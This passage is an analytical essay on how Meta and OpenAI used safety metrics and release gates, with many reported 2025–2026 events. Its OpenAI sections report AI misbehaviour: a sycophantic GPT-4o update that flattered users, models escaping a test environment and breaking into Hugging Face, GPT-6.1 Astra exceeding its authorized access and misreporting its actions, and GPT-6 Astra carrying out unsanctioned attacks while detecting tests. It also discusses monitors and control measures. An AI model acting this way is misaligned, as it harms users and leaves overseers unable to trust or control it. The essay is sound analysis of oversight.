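In 2024 Meta began charging higher ad prices to suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold. Advertisers bid for ads in an auction, and Meta handicaps the suspects with what it calls "penalty bids". The table shows how this could work in a simplified auction where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A suspect bids $10 for a slot, and two honest advertisers bid $8 and $7.

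| What Meta does to the suspect's bid | Whose ad runs | What Meta earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The suspect's | $8.00 |
| Divides it by 1.2, so it counts as $8.33 | The suspect's | $9.60 |
| Divides it by 1.5, so it counts as $6.67 | An honest advertiser's | $7.00 |
| Bans the suspect | An honest advertiser's | $7.00 |

A small penalty leaves the ad running and earns Meta an extra $1.60, while a penalty large enough to stop the ad costs Meta $1. A penalty price works like a weight, because a suspected scammer who expects to steal enough from users can pay it. Stone said the aim was to make suspected scammers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. If so, the penalties kept out at least some suspected scammers and did not simply add to Meta's profit.

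The policy looks worse in the case of Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deception, and responded by charging it more. Reuters later looked for the company's headquarters and found the address did not exist. Meta said it had since cut ties with Beijing Tengze but did not say when.

### A guardrail around revenue

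In February 2025, the manager in charge of vetting suspicious advertisers told the team to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails". For the first half of the year, the team could not take any action that might cost more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue. Revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million.

Meta's guardrail limited how much revenue the safety team could lose while reducing fraud. A guardrail for users would have limited fraud as the advertising business grew. The $135 million limit was less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the scam ads with higher legal risk. Revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. If these ads made up a fifth of the blocked revenue, the team could stop only $108 million of scam advertising.

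Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's message suggests that staff treated it as one, but the limit may have been flexible. Earlier in 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month, even though two months of that lost revenue would have used up nearly the whole allowance.

Another possibility is that the loss was smaller than it appears. When Meta removes an ad, another advertiser's ad takes the slot. In the bottom row of the auction table, for example, banning the suspect costs Meta $1 rather than $8. If Meta counted only the net loss, the team could remove fraudulent ads that brought in several times $135 million. That would also explain how executives could plan to cut the prohibited share of revenue by 2.8 percentage points in about a year while allowing enforcement to cost so little.

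Even a flexible limit can influence what a safety team does. Staff with a fixed allowance have a reason to pursue many small frauds and avoid a large account that could use up the allowance in a month. They also have less reason to look for cheap ways to cut fraud by more than the allowance permits.

### China

Meta's safety staff were briefly very successful against banned ads from China. China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad, and these ads brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Staff calculated that 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta created a team to deal with the problem, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

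Late that year, a document recorded that the team had been "asked to pause" its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team. It had earlier stopped verifying new Chinese ad agencies because of the harm they caused, but now let them back onto its platforms. It also shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, the prohibited share had risen back to about 16%.

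Meta found a remedy that worked and then stopped using it, whereas most of the organizations in earlier sections had a bad safety figure and did too little about it. Ten percentage points of $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or $900 million in six months. That is nearly seven times the limit Meta set for enforcement worldwide a few months later, though other ads would have replaced some of the lost revenue.

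Meta gives a different account. Stone said that the China team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that he told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg did. Moving a successful team to a worldwide problem can be sensible, since its methods might do more good elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why Meta let the agencies back in. Keeping them out needed few staff, and according to the document that recorded the decision, the purpose was to "unlock" revenue. Half of the advertising from the newly verified agencies broke the rules. Stone said Meta stopped verifying new agencies again in late 2024 because of this, so in that case Meta did reverse a decision that brought in money after a poor safety result.

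Meta found it easier to reject new agencies than to punish established ones. It sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies and pays them about 10% commission. If its software flags an ad from one of them, the ad keeps running until a person has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, over three quarters of it through agencies with this protection. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million, a tenth of the total, and still wanted to check that the ad growth staff wouldn't object. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

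Rob Leathern, who worked on business integrity at Facebook until 2020, told Lazarus that a platform could use a gate, measuring each agency's violation rate and dropping those that stayed above a threshold. In early 2025 Meta chose a weight instead and began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Many agencies don't seem to have changed their methods.

### Identity checks in Taiwan and clean search results in Japan

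Meta knew that checking the identity of every advertiser would probably reduce scams everywhere. Google announced such checks in 2020 and had covered more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025. Meta's staff estimated that they could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. The checks would cost about $2 billion worldwide, and blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Meta decided to require the checks only where the law did. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools, and that 70% of revenue already came from advertisers Meta considered verified.

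Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta staff had estimated that prohibited ads in Taiwan earned about $342 million a year, which 1,900 such fines would cancel out. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers there before the deadline. In 2025, Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations.

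Taiwan's digital ministry credits stricter regulation with reducing investment scam ads by 96%. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29% in the places that required it. The two figures may both be right, because the ministry's covers only one kind of scam and includes the effect of other measures, such as its own ad-scanning software. Meta's systems also showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which preserved much of the revenue, and staff noted that the harm moved too. A national fine can therefore give a company reason to improve a safety metric in one country while people elsewhere see more scams.

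Officials in Japan were measuring Meta's scam problem by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, for obvious scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, which they described as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Within a few months they could search for days without finding any, and a Japanese legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not impose a rule, and Meta began using the method in other countries.

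Stone's defense is that deleting an ad from the library also deletes it from Facebook and Instagram, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms. The deletions did remove those ads from the platforms, which benefited the people who would have seen them. But the searches had been useful to regulators as a rough sample of all the ads. Once Meta cleaned up the results of those particular searches, the searches no longer indicated how common scams were elsewhere on the platforms. A regulator could avoid this by drawing its own random sample of ad views, which would require access to Meta's data.

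Meta also points to a 58% fall in users' reports of scam ads over 18 months. That may well reflect a real improvement, but the number of reports also depends on whether people think reporting is worth the trouble. In 2023, staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta's goal was to reduce that share to 75%.

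### The jury verdicts of March 2026

American courts made harming users more expensive in 2026, in cases that mostly concerned children. On March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the jury found 75,000 violations of a state consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty, which works out to $5,000 per violation.

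The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram since she was 11, with Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million. Jurors saw internal documents, including one that said 11-year-olds were returning to Instagram at four times the rate for rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13 (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Another document read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

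Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they had a bad experience. This argument that safety is good for business is plausible for an app that bores or annoys people, but less so for one they find hard to put down, which is what the plaintiff alleged. Both companies argued that her difficulties had other causes, including abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

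The jury voted 10 to 2 against the companies. Meta said it would appeal both March verdicts, and YouTube said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman said the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that higher courts might reduce or cancel the awards.

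Larger sums followed. The table lists the main outcomes for Meta.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Amount | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico jury, child safety | $375 million | Will appeal |
| March 25 | Los Angeles jury, harm to one user | $4.2 million of $6 million | Will appeal |
| August 6 | New Mexico judge, public nuisance | $567 million | Will appeal |
| August 26 | Settlement with 52 attorneys general, teen safety | Up to $17.1 billion | Admits no wrongdoing |
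| October 21 | New Mexico judge, misleading statements about privacy and other matters | $25 billion | Expects to win on appeal |

The New Mexico child safety judgments came to $942 million, about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion. Meta's share price fell half a percent the next morning and regained most of that during the day (AP, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). The August settlement was worth more than a quarter of a year's profit (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). It also directly affects engagement, because Meta agreed to limit children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook and to stop sending them notifications during school hours (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

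Meta had little commercial reason to make such changes on its own. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in the states' trial that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people when they are not using its apps.

### Whether lawsuits discourage companies from measuring harm

A company that studies how its products hurt people creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had known their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. That knowledge would have been harder to prove if the companies had never studied the harm. If executives conclude that research is a legal risk, they may cancel it, and the company will then have no safety metrics.

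The worry is serious, but it doesn't apply equally to all companies. A study does the most damage in court if the company found a harm, did nothing and told the public that all was well. A company that fixes the harm can use the study in its defense. So lawsuits should mainly discourage research at companies that don't expect to act on the results, where the research was doing less good anyway. In practice the distinction is less clear, because researchers write down guesses and concerns that look terrible in court, and a company that fixes half of a problem still has a record of the half it didn't fix.

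Some of the most damaging evidence in Los Angeles was also commercial material rather than safety research. The figure about 11-year-olds measures how well the app retained users, and the line about tweens is business strategy. Meta couldn't stop collecting such figures without giving up the commercial metrics it pairs with safety metrics.

The October judgment suggests another way companies may respond. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found Meta had willfully lied 26 times, on subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation. The judge could have imposed far more than $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each come to $219 billion. Penalties for false statements give a company a reason to make its public claims match its internal figures, which it can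 do by reporting honestly, promising less, or not collecting the figures.

A company can also retain research but try to keep it out of court. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, so executives may ask lawyers to supervise sensitive studies. The judge who approved the August settlement raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Engineers who could use the research are unlikely to see it if only lawyers may circulate it.

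Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies to measure harm, so that companies would no longer benefit from not knowing about it. Medicare does something similar by paying hospitals less if they don't report quality data. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) addresses the fear of measuring harm by keeping its findings secret, but that works only because the owners of nuclear plants have their own reasons to act on them.

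### Staff cuts and automated review

In spring 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June, and that Meta planned to replace 90% of its review staff. Employees told the Guardian in November that "skeleton teams" now did the work and that some of these teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

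Meta had cut safety work before. By early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to limit their use of Meta's computers and "keep the lights on". Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

Meta argues that automated systems review content better than people do. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in the company's latest tests, AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. Automation also spares people from looking at violent and abusive material all day. It could also make prevalence much cheaper to measure, since software can judge 430,000 views in a launch test far more easily than a team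 of reviewers can.

Employees complain that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language. If an AI system makes 80 in English and 150 in other languages, and 90% of decisions are in English, it averages 87, which is 13% fewer than the human reviewers. Speakers of other languages would still get 50% more mistakes than before. Meta could answer the complaint by publishing its error rates for each language.

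If Meta used the same AI to enforce its rules and to measure prevalence, a scam the AI didn't recognize would stay on the platform and also go uncounted when it appeared in the sample. As scammers learned what the AI misses, measured prevalence could fall while actual fraud rose. Meta could guard against this by having people who don't answer to the enforcement team judge a random sample of views, which would take far fewer reviewers than checking every flagged post.

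## Release decisions at OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI tries new versions of ChatGPT on a small group of users before releasing them. In April 2025, a good result in one of these tests helped persuade the company to release an update that flattered people and encouraged some of them to act rashly. In September 2026, the day before a conference where it hoped to impress customers, the company cancelled a flagship model that had done badly in safety tests.

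### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Afterwards ChatGPT praised people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users instead of helping them *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trained, tested and released the update.

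During training, the model writes responses, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each signal has a weight, and the signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

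In the invented example below, a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The last two columns show the combined score when user ratings count for 20% and 40% of the total.

| | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, ratings at 20% | Total, ratings at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training discourages flattery when user ratings carry 20% of the weight, because the honest answer scores higher, but encourages it when they carry 40%. If two separate changes each move 20% of the weight to what users like, a team that tests them one at a time will approve both, and the combined model will flatter people. OpenAI's early assessment similarly found that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself.

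### The evidence before the launch

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence about the finished model.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the update | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Estimate of how useful the model would be |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off | Judgement |
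| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch | Could block a launch |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in a small group | Users seemed to like it | Evidence in favor of launching |

OpenAI also had some tests for deception and for made-up facts, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches.

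None of this evidence measured flattery. The company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process. Part of the reason may be that the tests that could block a release mostly covered users who wanted to do harm. Flattery harms the user, who often enjoys it. A more flattering model will therefore probably score higher in an A/B test based on usage and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which makes such a test misleading as a check for flattery.

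The only remaining reason to withhold the update was the testers' subjective doubts. OpenAI's leaders considered whether these were enough, and decided to launch because users had liked the update. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Testers also often have vague doubts about good updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Then only a quarter of the updates that make them uneasy are bad. But a one-in-four chance of a serious fault still seems like enough reason to test for another week, especially when hundreds of millions of people use the product. Waiting would also have done little harm, since OpenAI thought the update so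 subtle that it didn't proactively announce it.

### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. By then, users had posted examples of ChatGPT supporting dangerous decisions about their health, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025).

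OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or someone's judgement. But it didn't specify how bad a problem had to be to block a launch, so the people deciding would still have a lot of discretion.

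The Georgetown brief, by four former technology officials at American regulators, was sceptical. OpenAI had not disclosed who authorized the update or what results a model needed for release, and it had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. The brief also lists earlier signs of declining attention to safety. OpenAI had dissolved one safety team in 2024, and two weeks before the update the Financial Times had reported large cuts in testing time. More time on the existing tests would not have caught the problem with the update, because none of them measured it, though the cuts may well have mattered for other risks.

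Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had warned staff in October about intense competition and told them that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users, which strengthens the incentive to please people.

### A gate for dangerous capabilities

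OpenAI had a more formal gate for catastrophic risks, and it took effect in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development.

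OpenAI had good reason to take cyber risk seriously that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month, but OpenAI denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

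Both sides agree that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff. The division has some merit, because biology and security engineering require different expertise, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin was concerned that no single team still had the whole picture. Reporting to a head of safety is better than reporting to the head of a sales division, as the risk officer at Wells Fargo's Community Bank did, but the protection depends on how much authority the head of safety has.

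Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said an unreleased model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, acting on preliminary evidence before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had treated uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

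### What the August pause cost

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

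OpenAI did give a figure for monitoring. Automated systems now checked what models were doing during training and testing, and running them took about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* probably overstated this by describing it as a 20% increase in computing overhead during development. If the monitored activity accounted for 30% of development computing, for example, monitoring would add only 6% to the total. Even 6% would be a large expense for a company that needs as many chips as it can get.

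Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. That is hard to accept for all of the safeguards, because by OpenAI's own account it suspended some research immediately after the incident and spent the next weeks defining stronger requirements before work could resume. The finding about Astra's capabilities came later and led to further restrictions. A public failure and a formal threshold both contributed, and it's difficult to tell how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

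The threshold also delayed Astra's release only briefly. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and would need stronger safeguards, and the company released it that month as GPT-6 Astra. This is how the framework should work, because it requires safeguards before release rather than banning a capability. But OpenAI judged for itself whether its controls had improved enough, whereas Wells Fargo had to satisfy the Federal Reserve.

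### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it the same day.

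Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had trouble staying within what users had authorized and telling them accurately what it had done. The two failings are worse together, because a user who gets a false report can't easily discover that the model has overstepped.

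| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off | Worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations |
| Commercial case for release | Good user ratings and A/B tests | Expected major improvement in unsupervised work |
| Decision | Release, then withdrawal within days | No release |
| Cost of waiting | Small, since the update was minor | A missed October launch of a flagship model |
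| Public explanation | A company statement that named no decision maker | Statements by Jain, the head of safety systems |

In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that deception tests mostly tracked progress and did not directly block launches. Less than seventeen months later, a poor deception result helped block a flagship release. The test results seem to have influenced the decision, since OpenAI reversed a plan that would have made money because of them.

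The GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show that OpenAI would now act on the kind of warning it ignored in 2025. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update had only an impression, while Jain had test results that anyone in the company could compare with those of the previous model. Better measurement may explain much of the difference between the two decisions. OpenAI promised to block launches on judgement alone if necessary, but the GPT-6.1 decision doesn't test that promise.

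It is also unclear how much the decision hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users were promising to switch to models from its rival Anthropic, and that OpenAI had to announce the cancellation just before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers still had a strong new model to pay for. It also planned to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, the most expensive part of the work, in later versions.

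Releasing the model could also have been expensive. Companies that let an AI system work unsupervised need to know that it will do only what they authorized and report honestly on what it did. A model that fails at both is a worse product, and an accident at a large customer might have cost OpenAI more than a few weeks of sales. The GPT-4o update was different because users liked the fault. The case for safety in the 2026 decision was therefore easier to make than it first appears, because the test results also indicated a commercial risk.

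Requiring each model to be no worse than its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor is not very safe, because a company can meet it while keeping a poor safety record indefinitely. Jackson reports that on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use. Still, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and the cancellation applied only to its successor.

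### Who can stop a model

Jackson treats the cancellation as an apparently unilateral decision by OpenAI. Jain explained it to the press, but her statements don't establish whether she made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The group's findings are therefore advisory, however strict the thresholds sound.

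On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published guidelines that give individual executives more power over training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without written safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard a "north star" because nobody yet knows how to make such an argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

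卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines, lists the main steps:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including research executives, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If staff don't acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.
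- The leader responsible for a run answers for its safety case and for any incidents in performance reviews.

An individual veto is much stronger than a majority vote if reviewers judge independently. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of recognizing a dangerous run. At least one will object 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority will object only 50% of the time. But the reviewers all work for the same company, probably read the same documents, and know what a delay would do to the schedule. If this makes them all reach the same conclusion, the chance of a veto falls to 50%. The dissent report is useful here because it gives them an argument that the training team didn't write.

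The automatic pause takes some pressure off individuals, since nobody has to decide to stop an expensive run after an unanswered alert. It resembles the deficit rule in the English hospital rankings. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover training, so the vetoes do not apply to releases.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation also appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.

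The committee has more formal power than Wells Fargo's chief risk officer did, but it can only stop what it knows about. Wells Fargo's directors could also have intervened, but they relied on a badly understated count of dismissals. OpenAI's guidelines address this problem by giving the committee access to safety cases and giving auditors enough access to check them. Public accounts of the GPT-6.1 decision credit the company's staff rather than the committee with stopping the model, so they offer no evidence of how the committee would act if management wanted to go ahead.

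### Outside assessors inside the company

OpenAI had used outside testers before, but on restrictive terms. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text (METR, 2026).

In September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with as much access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

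| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
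| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |

Transluce's work is the most relevant to decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 because it checks the tests themselves. If OpenAI's deception tests miss most deception, a good result on them shouldn't reassure anyone. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can reveal which requests for access the company refused. It can take disputes with the company to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

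The main restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would presumably include a shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra. If Transluce found that OpenAI had misjudged such a model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. The restriction is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. But INPO at least shares its private ratings with a chief executive's peers, whereas OpenAI's assessors have no equivalent audience outside the company.

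Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. However, he noted a report that the firm had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for over $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

The pilot also falls short of what outside researchers had recommended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, called for continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI, and a more complete assessment is planned for early 2027. A company that knows when the assessors will leave could postpone a controversial decision until after they have gone, though there is no sign that OpenAI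 intends to.

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a launch; that power remains with the company's leaders and the board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Assurance may lead executives to rely more on a metric, as it did in the scorecard experiment by Libby and colleagues, but it can't force them to act.

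### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If Astra replaced GPT-6.1, the cancellation delayed the company's next flagship by two to six weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing releases. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, and staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't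 rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

The release of GPT-6.2 doesn't show how much safer it was than the model OpenAI had shelved. The company may have fixed the underlying problems, which it said it would work on. Or it may have trained the model until it passed the two tests that GPT-6.1 failed, without changing its behavior much elsewhere. OpenAI recognizes this danger in its guidelines and asks training teams to track whether models notice they are being tested and adjust their behavior. Transluce's assessment could help distinguish these possibilities, but it began only after the release.

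### How firmly the gate binds OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, and it later blocked one. Nobody outside the company is known to have ordered it to. This is the best evidence that OpenAI has a working release gate. The August pause is further evidence, because OpenAI followed a written rule about a threshold it had set before Astra existed.

Jackson doubts that the cancellation was a publicity stunt to make the model seem powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more reason than usual to avoid alarming investors.

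The run of incidents since July is a better alternative explanation. The failings that stopped GPT-6.1 were similar to those that had embarrassed OpenAI all summer, when its agents repeatedly exceeded their permitted access. The week before, the company had said it would pause training of its top models on tasks with external tools. In the multitask model, each incident raised B2, the value of safety to the company, because another could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

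This explanation is compatible with a working gate, and companies should learn from accidents. It matters because the effect may not last. After one year, Boeing dropped the heavy weight it had given safety in its bonuses. If OpenAI goes a year without an incident and a rival then releases a much better model, OpenAI's leaders will be under far more pressure to accept a model that falls slightly short of the bar.

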